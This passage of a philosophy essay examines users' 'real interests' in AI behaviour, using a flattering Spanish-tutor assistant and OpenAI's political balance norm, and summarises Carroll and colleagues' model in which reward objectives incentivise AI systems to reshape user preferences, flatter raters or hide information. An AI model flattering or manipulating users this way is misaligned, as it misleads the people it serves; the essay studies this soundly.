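Interests can also be defined without reference to what people want. In 2005 Lukes described welfare interests, the conditions people generally need to live satisfactory lives by their own standards, such as health, adequate nourishment, shelter and personal security. The theories he groups under this heading include John Rawls's primary goods and Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capabilities, which are roughly what people are really able to do and be. Conditions that damage your health are against your interests in this sense even if you seek them out.

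Nussbaum applies the idea to women in the north of India whose seclusion lets them do little more than look out from their houses. In a passage Lukes quotes, she calls this seclusion incompatible with fully human functioning. The women's acceptance of it does not change her judgement.

On this account, therefore, changing what people want does not change their real interests. A company could make the learner adore flattery without making flattery good for her. The account's weakness is that a list of needs short enough for most people to accept leaves most questions about AI behaviour norms open. The learner is healthy and housed, and she probably knows more Spanish than she did a year ago. Nussbaum's list includes practical reason, which covers the ability to reflect critically on the course of one's life, and a critic might argue that constant praise weakens it. A year of uncorrected Spanish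 is poor evidence for that. So by this standard the flattering assistant does not harm the learner, although an assistant that told her what she wanted to hear about her chest pains certainly would.

### The fully informed self

A third account bases real interests on what people would want without their mistakes. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, contrasts revealed preferences, which appear in people's choices, with ideal preferences, which they would have if they were rational and informed. Li is writing about training AI systems on revealed preferences. These can mislead because people are misinformed or have adapted to constrained circumstances.

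The philosopher Peter Railton gave one of the best-known versions of the informed-self account. On his view, a person's good is roughly what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of her would want for her as she actually is, with all her limits. The standard is not what the informed version would enjoy in her own idealised position.

An informed version of the learner would know how often she makes mistakes, that the praise is automatic, what a year of correction would have done for her, and how easily she gets discouraged. This informed learner would probably want corrections on most evenings and some encouragement, since the actual learner might otherwise give up. The account's main attraction is that it starts from the learner's own concerns but still allows that she is wrong about what serves them.

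The adviser in this account may not be a fit judge. David Sobel has argued that no single point of view can take in what every possible life would be like from the inside, because knowing one life changes how another would feel. For example, someone who has lived among friends in Seville and speaks Spanish easily can no longer enjoy an evening of speaking it badly the way a learner does. Connie Rosati has argued that absorbing so much information might change a person into someone whose wishes have no authority for the original person. More information may also fail to produce a firm preference. Li cites a study of two decision-making experiments in which about half of the participants chose in ways that did not fit standard models of rational preference.

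### Extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, went beyond full information in a 2004 proposal for a future AI far more capable than people. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed.

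Applied to one person, the idea considers how she wants to grow as well as what she would want with more information. If the learner is a little ashamed of needing so much praise, her wish to be someone who can take correction counts against the praise. She might give that wish less weight if she were fully informed but no braver.

But nobody can carry out the extrapolation or check the result. Each step away from the actual person also makes the answer depend more on the choices of whoever specifies the procedure. The extrapolated wishes of different people, or even of one person, may also conflict. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, argues that values are plural and often have no common measure. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery without being the single best profession for them, because several professions may be eligible and none worse than the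 others. If so, the learner's extrapolated volition might favour candour, but it might as easily favour giving up Spanish and spending her evenings with the neighbours, in which case neither version of the assistant would serve her.

### Comparing the verdicts

Judged by her needs, the learner is fine. A fully informed adviser would probably want mostly candour for her, and an extrapolation might yield candour or neither. Under the test of relative autonomy, she would have to spend time away from the product and then choose. These accounts differ less over the facts about her than over which consideration is decisive. Her needs can be assessed today, but the choices of her informed and extrapolated selves have to be predicted, because she will never be either of them. Only relative autonomy leaves the choice to her, and she has not yet been in a position to make it.

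A critic has a much stronger case where the accounts agree. If an assistant tells a user that her chest pains are nothing to worry about, her health is at stake, an informed version of her would want the truth, and almost anyone who chose freely would too. Clean air in Gary was such a case. The case against the balance norm is much weaker, because two-sided answers about a court ruling threaten nobody's basic needs, and informed people would still differ over whether they wanted the assistant to take a side.

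The accounts also differ on whether it matters how a want arose. The philosopher Christine Swanton holds that we should not discount a want because of its origin when working out someone's interests. *Interests in Political Theory* objects that she overlooks a difference between two examples, brainwashing and a machine that gives its user pleasure. A person can choose the machine knowing what it does, whereas brainwashing produces the want itself. If the learner had switched on a setting labelled "praise only", she would resemble someone who chose the machine. If the praise was a default that gave her the taste for it, her case resembles brainwashing in a very mild way. Lukes's theory concerns wants that power produces in this second way, but such a want can still be good for the person who has it.

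Tasioulas would doubt that contentment settles the matter in either case. He objects to theories that equate well-being with an end state such as pleasure or satisfied preferences, because a government could produce that state by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. He thinks the core of well-being is successful engagement with valuable pursuits. The learner is more active than someone who drinks the drugged water, since she writes in Spanish every evening. But she can't tell from the praise whether she is succeeding, because it never varies with the quality of her work.

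### Developers also ascribe interests to users

AI companies claim to do more than give people what they want, so a critic who talks about people's real interests is less presumptuous than she may sound. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". On the liberal conception, an extra hour that a user chooses to spend chatting is in her interests. OpenAI must be using some other standard if it regards some of those hours as non-beneficial.

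OpenAI's wording has leaned towards different accounts at different times. In February 2025 it wrote that its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda, which is close to relative autonomy. That month's Model Spec also allowed the assistant to push back politely when a request went against the user's best interests. The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted future models to act as a firm sounding board instead of handing out praise. The learner's assistant would therefore have broken OpenAI's norms.

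The current Spec comes nearest to the informed-self account in a passage that thezvi quotes. Under that passage, the model may predict a user's more considered response but may not treat the prediction as her choice. This is a version of Lukes's safeguard, since the developer may form a hypothesis about what she would want but only she can confirm it. The safeguard does little for a user who never has occasion to confirm anything, because someone at the company still decides whether her assistant is flattering or candid.

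Anthropic writes in *Claude's constitution* that the people who create powerful AI models can help them "embody the best in humanity". What is best in people is not the same as what they want, and someone has to judge it. Anthropic names Amanda Askell as the document's primary author and credits many other contributors, including several Claude models.

These published aims show that developers and their critics make the same kind of claim about users' real interests. Developers also have a commercial stake in what those interests are, because the more time with their product they judge to be good for users, the more of it they can seek with a clear conscience.

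### A formal model of changing preferences

Most methods for training AI systems avoid the question by assuming that people's preferences stay the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work out what happens when that assumption is false.

The starting point is a standard tool, the Markov decision process. A system in state s takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′ with some probability, and the system receives a reward R(s, a, s′). The aim is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward over a horizon of H steps.

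Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so a person can evaluate the same step differently at different times. The AI's actions can change θ as well as s. If no policy is best according to every θ the person could reach, they call the problem normatively ambiguous.

Their main example concerns Bob and an AI system that can show him conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob gives this a score of −100. Seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. If the system simply adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total is −100 after the first exposure, 0 after the second and +100 after the third. For any horizon longer than two steps, its best policy is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him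 one, even though he was against it at the start and even if nobody programmed the system to manipulate him.

Carroll and colleagues define the system's influence on Bob relative to a baseline, which is how his reward function would have evolved if the system had done nothing. A policy influences him if it makes his reward function evolve differently. An objective creates an incentive to influence him if every optimal policy for that objective influences him. The baseline has the same role as Lukes's relevant counterfactual. Like Oberman, Carroll and colleagues assume that it is known, though they acknowledge that it is hard to establish in practice.

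They also prove a result for a simple class of cases in which one action permanently changes the person. If the average score the system can earn after the change is higher than the best average available without it, the change will produce a higher total score over a long enough horizon. Shortening the horizon only partly solves this. A system that looks one step ahead may serve clickbait because it pleases people immediately, without accounting for the later loss of trust that a longer horizon would reveal.

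### Candour and flattery in numbers

The Spanish learner's case can be put in the same form, with invented numbers. At the start she scores a month of candour at 6 and a month of flattery at 5. A month of flattery changes her scores to 3 for candour and 9 for flattery, while a month of candour leaves them unchanged.

By the learner's first scores, candour is better than flattery, 6 to 5. But if the assistant flatters her, she comes to give flattery 9, and if it is candid, she still gives candour 6, so by these later scores flattery is better. Both calculations are correct. The first uses her judgement before the assistant affected it, and the second uses her judgement after she has lived with the result.

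The figures 9 and 6 come from two different states of mind, so they may not be on the same scale. A month of praise might make people give higher marks in general, but that cannot be the full explanation, because her score for candour fell. Even if scores cannot be compared between the two states, her preference still changes from candour when she has not been flattered to flattery when she has.

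Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give an AI system in such cases. The table applies each one to the learner over a year, on the assumption that she would have kept her first scores without an assistant and that one month of flattery changes them permanently.

| Objective | Scores that count | Result over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has during each month | Flattery, 104 to 72 |
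| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Flattery, 108 to 72 |
| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | Candour, 72 to 60 |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those she would have had without the assistant | Candour, 72 to 60 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has during each month, with any influence on them forbidden | Candour, because flattery is forbidden |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking one month ahead | Candour, 6 to 5 each month |
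| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Whichever the designer's set favours |
| ParetoUD | All the sets she could come to have | Depends on how she scores having no assistant |

The real-time result depends on how many months are counted. Candour scores 6 points every month, while flattery scores 5 in the first month and 9 in each later one. Candour is ahead by 6 to 5 after one month, but flattery is ahead by 14 to 12 after two, and its lead then grows by three points a month. A company would therefore pick candour if it judged its assistant by one month of satisfaction, but flattery if it judged by a whole year.

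Four of the eight objectives favour candour here, but Carroll and colleagues find that each of them fails elsewhere. Initial reward locks people into the preferences first recorded. If the company did not ask the learner for her scores until after a month of flattery, it would record 3 and 9 and keep flattering her, even if she later changed her mind for reasons of her own. Initial reward can also push people away from their starting state. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his first wish makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he is unhappy.

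The remaining three also have drawbacks. With natural-shifts reward, the system no longer aims to help a person improve beyond what would have happened anyway. Constrained real-time reward may leave the system nothing useful to do, and in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues tried, the only policy it allowed was to do nothing. Myopic reward makes a system less capable and still permits influence that works within one step, such as clickbait.

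ParetoUD, their own proposal, is meant to be cautious. A policy is acceptable only if it scores at least as high as having no system under every reward function the person could reach. The designer then discards any acceptable policy that scores no higher than another under every reward function and lower under at least one. In the learner's case, the result depends on how she scores a month with no assistant. If she gives it 0 in both states of mind, candour and flattery are both acceptable and neither beats the other in both, so the criterion does not choose between them. If she gives it 4 in both, year-round candour is ruled out, because she would give it only 3 once flattered, while flattery passes with 5 and 9. Candour would then be excluded because of a state of mind that she reaches only through flattery.

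The informed self and extrapolated volition both fall under privileged reward. Carroll and colleagues list Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition as an example. They see nothing wrong with the objective if the designer picks a reward function that leads to good behaviour, but picking one is a normative choice that the mathematics does not determine. People may also be unable to reach the states they aspire to, and allowing for such states would require further normative judgements.

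Current practice is closer to the objectives that led to flattery. Carroll and colleagues liken recommender systems trained on engagement to real-time reward. They compare the usual training of language models on human ratings to final reward, since raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. This creates an incentive for a model to win raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The comparison is loose, and they also list the same method as an example of myopic reward.

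Lukes cites a test by the political theorist William Connolly. As a first approximation, policy x is more in a person's interest than policy y if that person, having experienced the results of both, would choose x. The test does not avoid the problem in this example, because it favours flattery whichever option comes first. The learner ends up scoring candour 3 and flattery 9 in either order, assuming candour still changes nothing when it comes second. Experiencing both options makes her better informed, but flattery also changes how she judges them.

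The later scores should sometimes count. Suppose that the 6 is for pop songs and the 5 for string quartets, and that a month of quartets changes the scores to 3 and 9. Most people would call that an education, and few would want the first scores to decide. The numbers are the same as before, so the scores alone cannot distinguish learning from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, whose story can be changed to make the influence look desirable while the mathematics stays the same.

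### Preferences in layers

Carroll and colleagues note as a further limit that a person in their model can score what the AI does but cannot directly score a change in their own preferences. The learner might well have a view about such a change. She could say in January that she wants correction even if she would come to prefer praise. Lukes mentions such preferences about preferences as one way of understanding well-being.

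*Constructive Alignment* builds on the model and tries to account for views of this kind. It treats a person's preferences as layers that can conflict: short-term wants, practical goals, longer commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. The learner wants praise tonight, aims to be understood in Seville, thinks of herself as someone who finishes what she starts, and values honesty. A rating at the end of a session will probably capture her wish for praise much better than the other three.

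On this view, AI systems will inevitably influence people's preferences, and influence is not bad in itself, so the task is to govern it. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that people's values should develop in ways that are coherent, endorsed on reflection and based on sound knowledge, and that limit manipulation and leave people more capable when the future is uncertain. These conditions would count against the learner's assistant, since her belief in her own fluency rests on uninformative praise.

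They are harder to apply once her preferences have changed. In January the learner could endorse candour on reflection, saying that she wants to improve. After a month of praise, she could endorse flattery on reflection, saying that she has enough criticism at work and does this for fun. Somebody would have to decide whether the second answer was a discovery about herself or an effect of the product.

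## The objection that the critic's own values decide

Suppose a critic claims that the balance norm harms people who are content with it. She says they like two-sided answers about politics, but these answers keep them from learning when one side's factual claims are much weaker, which they would be better off knowing. A defender of the norm replies that the critic prefers answers that say which side is right, and is presenting her own preference as other people's interest.

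Someone who raises this objection could mean that no evidence could prove the critic wrong, that the user she has in mind could not exist, that she picked hypothetical conditions that suit her conclusion, or that she looks down on people who disagree with her. Polsby made the first complaint in the 1960s against earlier theorists of class interests, and critics of Lukes have made the others since his book appeared in 1974. A reply to one of these complaints may not answer another.

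### Whether any evidence could prove her wrong

Polsby wanted researchers to take agreement and disagreement at face value. On his view, members of a class who disagree have conflicting interests, and classes that agree have interests in harmony. His argument against real interests has three premises. A claim about power is empirical only if some evidence could refute it. The main evidence about people's interests is what they say and do. An analyst who assigns real interests to people dismisses this evidence as false consciousness whenever it contradicts her. It follows that no evidence could refute her.

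The critic of the balance norm can easily fall into this pattern. If users rate two-sided answers highly, she says they have got used to them, and if they keep the default after seeing the alternatives, she says the habit must be strong.

But the critic doesn't have to argue this way. Lukes insists that evidence can refute claims about real interests, so she should say in advance what would change her mind. She might predict that most people who spend two months with an assistant that gives verdicts will choose to keep it. Her prediction fails if they go back to two-sided answers.

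The critic could still try to save her theory by saying that two months were too short to undo the habit. This raises Wolfinger's dilemma again, since the failure could mean that power is at work or that the theory is wrong. But researchers in every field can blame a failed prediction on some interference, and they can check that explanation by asking what else the interference would cause. If habit explains the result, people who have used ChatGPT for one year should be easier to win over than people who have used it for four. If they are not, the critic should stop blaming habit.

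Lukes similarly asks researchers to look for observable mechanisms of the third dimension of power, ways of falsifying claims about it, and cases that the other two views cannot explain. He adds that if these attempts fail, the power may still exist, and we may only lack the tools to detect it. He is right, but that possibility gives the critic no grounds for accusing anybody.

Polsby's own rule has the fault he complains about, because if agreement always counts as harmony, no evidence could show that people had agreed to something that harmed them. Lukes objects that such a rule excludes false consensus "by definitional fiat". The demand for evidence therefore applies to both sides, and the critic fails to meet it only if she refuses to name anything that would count against her claim.

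### Taking people at their word

Polsby also thought it inappropriate for outsiders to treat an issue as important when the people of a town do not. This complaint would remain even if the critic's predictions came true, because it depends on the assumption that people are the best judges of what matters to them. Since the critic is an outsider, the defender concludes that any harm she finds reflects her values and not those of the people she describes as harmed.

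Lukes answers that counting only people's present wants is itself a value judgement. The defender of the balance norm makes at least two such judgements. He assumes that what users want now counts for more than what they would want after trying something else, and that it makes no difference how they came to have their present wants.

These assumptions rest on what Lukes calls the minimal view of freedom, that people are free as long as nobody interferes with their doing what they currently prefer, however they came to prefer it. On this view, a user who gets two-sided answers and likes them is as free as she could be. Lukes finds it hard to deny that it also matters whether people's preferences are their own. He quotes Nussbaum's complaint that the minimal view leaves no room to criticise preferences that come from habit, fear or low expectations.

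This reply shows that the defender has values too, but it doesn't support the critic's. If anything, the defender has an advantage when someone has to act. If OpenAI defers to users and the defender is wrong, users keep something they like. If OpenAI changes the default on the critic's advice and she is wrong, it has overridden users without benefiting them. But the advantage is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI chose the present default too.

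Lukes goes further and calls power an "essentially contested" concept, a term he takes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie for concepts whose proper use people will always dispute. Reasonable people may agree about all the facts and still disagree about where power lies, because their moral and political views differ. K. I. Macdonald called this claim technically mistaken and pernicious. Lukes answered in *A Reply to K. I. Macdonald* (1977) that Macdonald had not shown what the mistake was or why the claim was pernicious.

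A harder problem is that Lukes also claims that his own view of power is better than its rivals. He reports that critics find the two claims incompatible, since nobody could be right in a dispute that has no correct answer. The claims are compatible if "better" means that a view survives comparison with the alternatives. Lukes says the only way he knows to defend his view is to test it against the most plausible alternatives, as he does with Scott's. The critic of the balance norm can do the same. She cannot prove that her standard is correct, but she can show what the defender's standard would force him to accept. For example, he would have to say that an assistant that reassured people about their chest pains was serving their interests as long as they liked it.

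### Removing the influence

Bradshaw, who published the first critique of Lukes's book in 1976, complained that Lukes was using a Marxist idea in a very non-Marxist way. Marxists had a theory for identifying workers' interests. The Hungarian philosopher György Lukács, for instance, derived the true consciousness of a class from its position in production, not from the sum or average of what its members thought. Lukes gave up that theory and relied on what people would choose under relative autonomy.

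Bradshaw objected that imagining B without A's power is not enough to find out what B really wants, because other people and institutions have also shaped B's wants. By his reasoning, we should imagine B without their power too. If we carry on, we approach what he called "a ridiculously barren, asocial arena", where nobody has any wants to discover.

The second step is the weak one. Lukes required B to choose independently of A's power, not of society as a whole. Not all social shaping amounts to power, either. The philosopher Charles Taylor, whom Lukes quotes, points out that people generally come to like the food they ate as children. He says that calling this domination by their culture would make the word useless.

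Most of Bradshaw's difficulty therefore disappears if the critic makes a narrow claim. Without OpenAI's default, a user would still be an ordinary woman who reads the news and argues with her brother. The objection is much stronger against sweeping claims, such as the claim that technology companies taught the whole modern world to want convenience, because nobody can say with any confidence what people would be like if that had never happened.

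The narrow claim also supports a more limited conclusion. Suppose that without ChatGPT the user would have got her politics from a partisan broadcaster and learned to expect every account of a court ruling to end in a verdict for her side. Her preference for verdicts would be independent of OpenAI, but that wouldn't make it a better guide to her interests. To say which choice to trust, the critic has to decide which of the other influences on her are harmless.

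### Who chooses the conditions

Benton pressed this objection in 1981. Lukes had said that B, not A, identifies B's real interests. Benton replied that B does not identify them when the choice is only hypothetical, because an external observer has to judge how B would choose under conditions that do not hold now and perhaps never will. Even a well-meaning observer is then ascribing interests to someone else.

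He added four more specific difficulties. The table applies them to a critic who thinks that ChatGPT's users would choose verdicts under better conditions.

| Benton's difficulty | The case of the ChatGPT user | What the critic can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows when A has withdrawn enough power | She stops using ChatGPT but still expects two-sided answers | Compare people after absences of different lengths and see whether their choices settle |
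| A third party, C, may be influencing B | She moves to a rival product with its own default | Compare people who moved to different products or to none |
| The observer decides which conditions count | The critic favours two months of verdicts, and the defender favours an ordinary month with the settings explained | Give reasons for her choice, since data alone cannot make it |
| The person who chooses may no longer be B | She would have to have grown up in a society with different politics and schools | Keep to changes that leave the person recognisable, such as a few months without a product |

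Evidence can help with the first two difficulties. The last is serious only if the critic imagines a very different society, because a smaller change, such as two months away from ChatGPT, leaves a woman the same person.

The third difficulty remains. Suppose that in a trial, users prefer verdicts after two months of receiving them, but prefer two-sided answers after a month with the settings explained. The critic can say that the first group had lived with the alternative, and the defender can say that the second group had not spent two months getting used to something new. Both have a reason to give one choice more weight, but no further trial will show which reason is better.

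If the critic actually runs the trial, part of Benton's objection no longer applies, because the volunteers choose for themselves and she does not have to predict what they would say. But she has still chosen the circumstances in which she asks them.

### Interests relative to a purpose

In 2005 Lukes answered Benton by giving up the idea of a definitive list of real interests. He argued that what counts as a real interest depends on what the researcher wants to explain, her framework and her methods, all of which she has to justify. If she wants to explain why workers put up with capitalism, the relevant interests may be material. For a rational choice theorist, they may be what people would choose from a wider set of options. For Nussbaum, they concern capabilities that existing arrangements deny people.

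Two inquiries can therefore reach different findings about whether the balance norm serves the same user's interests, and both could be true. A researcher who wants to know why people keep using ChatGPT might count quick and inoffensive answers among users' interests, and the norm serves these well. One who wants to know why voters hold false beliefs would count accurate information, and the norm may sometimes work against that.

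This is a good answer to Benton as far as explanation goes, because nobody expects an economist and a doctor to describe people's interests in the same way. But the critic also claims that the norm harms people and that OpenAI should take the harm seriously. The defender can accept that the norm works against users' interest in accurate beliefs and add that it serves their interest in keeping a company's political judgements out of their conversations. The critic then has to show that accurate beliefs should matter more here. Lukes says that researchers must justify their purposes, but he doesn't say how to choose between two purposes that both seem reasonable.

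Lukes does defend the critic's right to judge from outside. He thinks Marxists deserved criticism for looking only at class, and for how confidently party officials told workers what their real interests were, but he denies that taking an external view is itself a fault. Anyone who says power has shaped people's wants has to use some standard other than those wants. The defender needs one too, because when he says users' contentment with the balance norm is genuine, he is also judging them from outside, and their contentment alone can't show whether he is right.

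### The paradox of emancipation

Benton also argued that Lukes's view leads to what he called the paradox of emancipation. In outline:

1. People under the third dimension of power cannot recognise their real interests, because that power has distorted how they see them.
2. They could free themselves only if they recognised those interests.
3. If somebody else frees them, that person or group has to decide what their interests are, and so becomes a new power over them.

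If all three statements are true, people cannot free themselves, and if they accept help they get a new master. Getting a new master was a real worry for Benton's readers in 1981, since socialist states claimed to rule in the workers' real interests.

The first statement is too strong as a description of how power usually works. When Lukes introduced the third dimension, he wrote of preventing grievances "to whatever degree", which allows for partial success. He also cites the black American thinker W. E. B. Du Bois on "double consciousness", in which people see themselves through the eyes of others who look down on them. Lukes takes this as evidence that dominated people never fully accept a demeaning picture of themselves.

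ChatGPT users are in a far easier position, because a company that influences what they expect from political answers leaves most other standards unchanged. An accountant who uses ChatGPT for both work and politics might notice that it tells her plainly when her arithmetic is wrong, yet presents two economic forecasts as matters of disagreement even though one has already failed. She can apply her professional standard to the political answers without a critic telling her what her interests are.

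The third statement treats helping people and deciding for them as the same thing. A critic can tell users that a rule produces the two-sided answers, show them what an answer with a verdict would look like, and leave the choice to them. She still has some influence because she selects the examples, but much less than if she made the choice herself.

Benton's warning applies more directly to developers. Suppose OpenAI concluded that verdicts were in users' real interests and switched everyone to them without asking. Even if the company were right about those interests, it would still be imposing a new default in place of the old one.

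### Benton's view of power without interests

Benton himself proposed defining power without mentioning interests, as the extent to which agents have the capabilities and resources to achieve their objectives. Researchers can then ask what OpenAI and its users are each trying to do, and which of them could succeed if their objectives clashed, without having to say what is good for users.

This definition makes it easy to describe OpenAI's power over the default. It is less helpful with the third dimension, where users' objectives may themselves have changed. If users come to want the answers the company wants to give, there is no clash of objectives to examine. A researcher could count the ability to change people's objectives among the company's capabilities, but she could not tell from the definition whether users had lost anything by the change.

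Lukes moved some way towards Benton in 2005, when he defined power as agents' ability to bring about significant effects, by furthering their own interests or by affecting other people's for better or worse. He kept interests in the definition because people affect each other all the time, and a researcher needs to know which effects matter. A researcher who uses Benton's definition still has to decide this, only later. OpenAI can achieve its objectives in thousands of ways, including its choice of typeface, and anyone who studies its political defaults instead has already judged what matters to users.

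### Dupes and academics

The political scientist Colin Hay objected on other grounds. He accused Lukes of reviving false consciousness, and with it a "deeply condescending" picture of ordinary people as ideological dupes and academics as enlightened. Hay argues that a critic who says power has shaped people's wants must assume that they cannot see their own interests but that she can. Academics grow up and work under the same powers as everyone else, so he sees no justification for this exception and concludes that the critic's claim is both insulting and unfounded.

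Lukes replies that the concept of false consciousness, suitably refined, is neither patronising nor presumptuous. Using the concept means recognising that power can work against people's interests by misleading them and so distorting their judgement. This shifts attention from a defect in the person to what happened to her. A doctor who prescribes a useless drug because the manufacturer hid the trial results is not a fool. Lukes also says that everybody is prone to wishful thinking and to errors caused by how a question is framed, and that publicity experts exploit these weaknesses. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, warnings did not stop people's opinions from shifting, and there is no reason to think a professor would have done better.

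This answers the insult but not the question of what entitles the critic to her view. McCoy (2014), in *"False Consciousness" and Democracy*, regards this as the most fundamental objection to the idea of false consciousness. He quotes a writer named Rosen, who asks what entitles such observers to assume that they have reached "the vantage-point of truth and enlightenment". The best answer is that the critic may have read something that a user has not. If she knows from a study that an assistant praises good and bad Spanish alike, she has a reason to doubt the praise, and she can show the learner the study. She doesn't need to be wiser than the learner in general, and she has no special standing on anything the study leaves out.

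People can be misled only if there is something to get wrong. The Spanish learner falsely believes that the praise reflects the quality of her work. Whether the balance norm misleads people depends on the topic. If a user asks whether a vaccine causes a certain illness, and the answer presents two sides as equals when the evidence overwhelmingly favours one, it gives her a false impression even if each sentence is true. But in OpenAI's example of the court ruling, much of the disagreement is about how courts and agencies should share power. A reader who comes away thinking that both positions are respectable is probably not mistaken.

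Followers of the French philosopher Michel Foucault might doubt that anyone is entitled to make such judgements. He wrote of regimes of truth, the arrangements through which power determines what a society counts as true. On an extreme reading, the critic's belief that praise should reflect quality is as much a product of power as the learner's enjoyment of praise. Lukes replies that if power produced all our judgements, nobody could intelligibly resist it, and Foucault would have had no basis for criticising anything.

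The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt thinks Lukes draws too sharp a contrast. According to the abstract of his essay in *Looking For Like-ness* (2011), he finds important family resemblances between the Marxist theory of ideology and the critique of truth regimes. If he is right, the critic should examine the history of her own standards too. Perhaps she likes verdicts because her profession rewards people for reaching them. That would not show that verdicts are bad for users, but it would be a reason to check whether people in other professions agree with her.

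### Judging how wants were formed

The critic could try to avoid these problems by asking only how users came to want what they do, not what they ought to want. By Elster's standard, people have autonomous wants if they control the processes that form their desires, or at least are not in the grip of processes they do not identify with. A person who trains herself to enjoy running has an autonomous want, but the fox who stops wanting the grapes because he can't reach them does not.

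To apply the standard to the balance norm, the critic explains to the user that a company chose the default, and that a person who has seen no other kind of answer may come to prefer it for that reason. She then asks whether the user minds having formed a preference in this way. Some users will say they are glad of it, as people are often glad of a strict teacher. Others will feel that somebody made a decision for them. Either way, the user answers the question, and the critic does not have to claim that verdicts are good for anyone.

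Hardly anyone controls the process that gave them their taste in food, and Taylor is surely right that this is no reason to suspect the taste. Such tastes pass Elster's test only because people identify with their upbringing. But upbringing can also produce that identification. Many of the Victorian wives whom Mill described would presumably have endorsed the education that taught them to submit. To discount their endorsement, a critic needs further grounds, such as the injustice of the law that made wives dependent on their husbands.

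Lukes agrees with Nussbaum that we should hesitate before concluding that women without options endorse the lives they lead, but he adds that people with options may not endorse their lives either if someone has skewed the options. A user who picks a tone from ChatGPT's settings menu makes her own choice in one sense, but OpenAI decides what is on the menu. So the critic has to judge how good a set of options must be before a choice from it counts as the user's own.

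We also can't learn much about whether satisfying a want does harm from how the want arose. Someone might start exercising because an app manipulated her into it and be much healthier as a result. Someone else might take up smoking with full information and no pressure. If the critic finds that a default formed users' taste for balance without their knowledge, she has a reason to treat their contentment as weak evidence for the norm, but she does not yet have evidence that the norm is bad for them.

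This is still useful because it lets her make a smaller claim that needs fewer assumptions. She can say that OpenAI should not cite users' contentment as proof that the norm serves them, without claiming that the norm harms them.

### Where the value premise enters

If she wants to keep the larger claim, she should write it out in full:

1. By default, users who ask about disputed political questions get two-sided answers, and most of them are content with these.
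2. On some of these questions one side's factual claims are much weaker, and the answers give users the impression that the sides are about equal.
3. OpenAI's default led users to expect such answers, and the company could have chosen another.
4. Without that default, many of these users would prefer to hear which claims are weaker, even at the cost of getting a company's judgement on a political matter.
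5. What they would prefer without the default is a better guide to their interests than what they prefer now.

She concludes that on these questions the norm works against the interests of many contented users.

Researchers could gather evidence on the first four statements by surveying users, asking specialists to check a sample of answers, and comparing people who have lived with different defaults. No survey or trial could establish the fifth, the value premise, because it concerns which of two real preferences deserves more weight.

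The critic could drop the fifth statement and argue that people need to know which political claims are weaker, whatever they prefer. The word "need" then brings in the value premise. McCoy, following William Connolly, argues that a claim about needs always has three parts: a person needs something in order to do, be or become something else. Children need calcium to grow healthy bones, and hardly anyone asks why they should want healthy bones. Users might need verdicts on political claims to base their votes on accurate beliefs. Someone who uses ChatGPT to follow the news for entertainment could accept this and reply that she has no such purpose. The critic would then have to argue that she ought to have it.

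The critic would also have to weigh a person's interests against each other. McCoy observes that when we say people are acting against their interests, we usually mean that one option was clearly best for them on balance. McCoy uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's example of a professor who could spend a few months doing research in Europe, though her family life would suffer somewhat. Nobody can say which choice is in her best interest without deciding how much each part of her life should count. The user of ChatGPT has a similar conflict between learning which claims are weaker and keeping a company's opinions out of her politics.

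The critic needs to add the fewest values of her own when she can start from a user's aims. McCoy distinguishes passing wants from deep-rooted and stable aims, and notes that people who know their aims can still be wrong about how to achieve them. *How Are Ideologies False?* (Leiter 2025) treats mistakes about intrinsic interests as only one of two kinds of mistake that people make about their interests. Suppose a user says that she wants to vote on the facts and believes that two-sided answers give her the facts. The critic can show her a case in which they didn't. Since the aim is the user's own, the critic only has to assume that it deserves respect. The defender, who wants to take people at their word, can hardly object to that.

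### Whether saying so is enough

The critic answers part of the defender's complaint by stating her value premise openly. He can no longer say that she has hidden her values behind a claim about facts. Users can also see the premise and reject it. A user might say that she already knows some political claims are weaker than others, and that she would rather work out which ones for herself than hear it from OpenAI. The critic has to take this seriously, because it is the kind of considered judgement that she says she wants to find.

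The defender should also state his premise, which is that what people like under a default they did not choose is the best guide to their interests. He may be right, but he has only assumed this, and surveys of contented users cannot support either his premise or the critic's.

The critic's values also do not decide the whole question. If specialists found few misleading answers, or if people who had never used ChatGPT liked balance just as much, she would have to withdraw her claim without any change in her values. Someone who shares none of her values could check both findings.

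How much disagreement is left depends on the value. Lukes admits that even the case of Gary rests on a value judgement, and he cites Crenson's remark that this judgement depends on the observer's opinion of the value of human life. Few people will contest that opinion. Yet even a person's interest in staying alive can conflict with something she holds more important. Lukes mentions fundamentalist Christians who refuse life-saving treatment because they believe it would violate God's will and damn them eternally.

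Flattery about someone's health or savings is nearly as easy to judge as the pollution in Gary. But people who fully understand the balance norm will still disagree about whether they want political verdicts from a company. The critic can reasonably say that the norm works against users who want to know which factual claims are weaker and think they are being told. She has no good basis for saying that it harms users who understand what the norm leaves out and still prefer it.

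## Evidence of what people would otherwise want

The critic of the balance norm claims that, without OpenAI's default, many users would prefer to be told which political claims are weaker. Nobody can observe what the same users would have wanted without ChatGPT, so she has to argue from what people do when their situation changes. Lukes thinks such evidence can support a claim about the third dimension of power, although he says it will never be conclusive.

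### The evidence Lukes accepts

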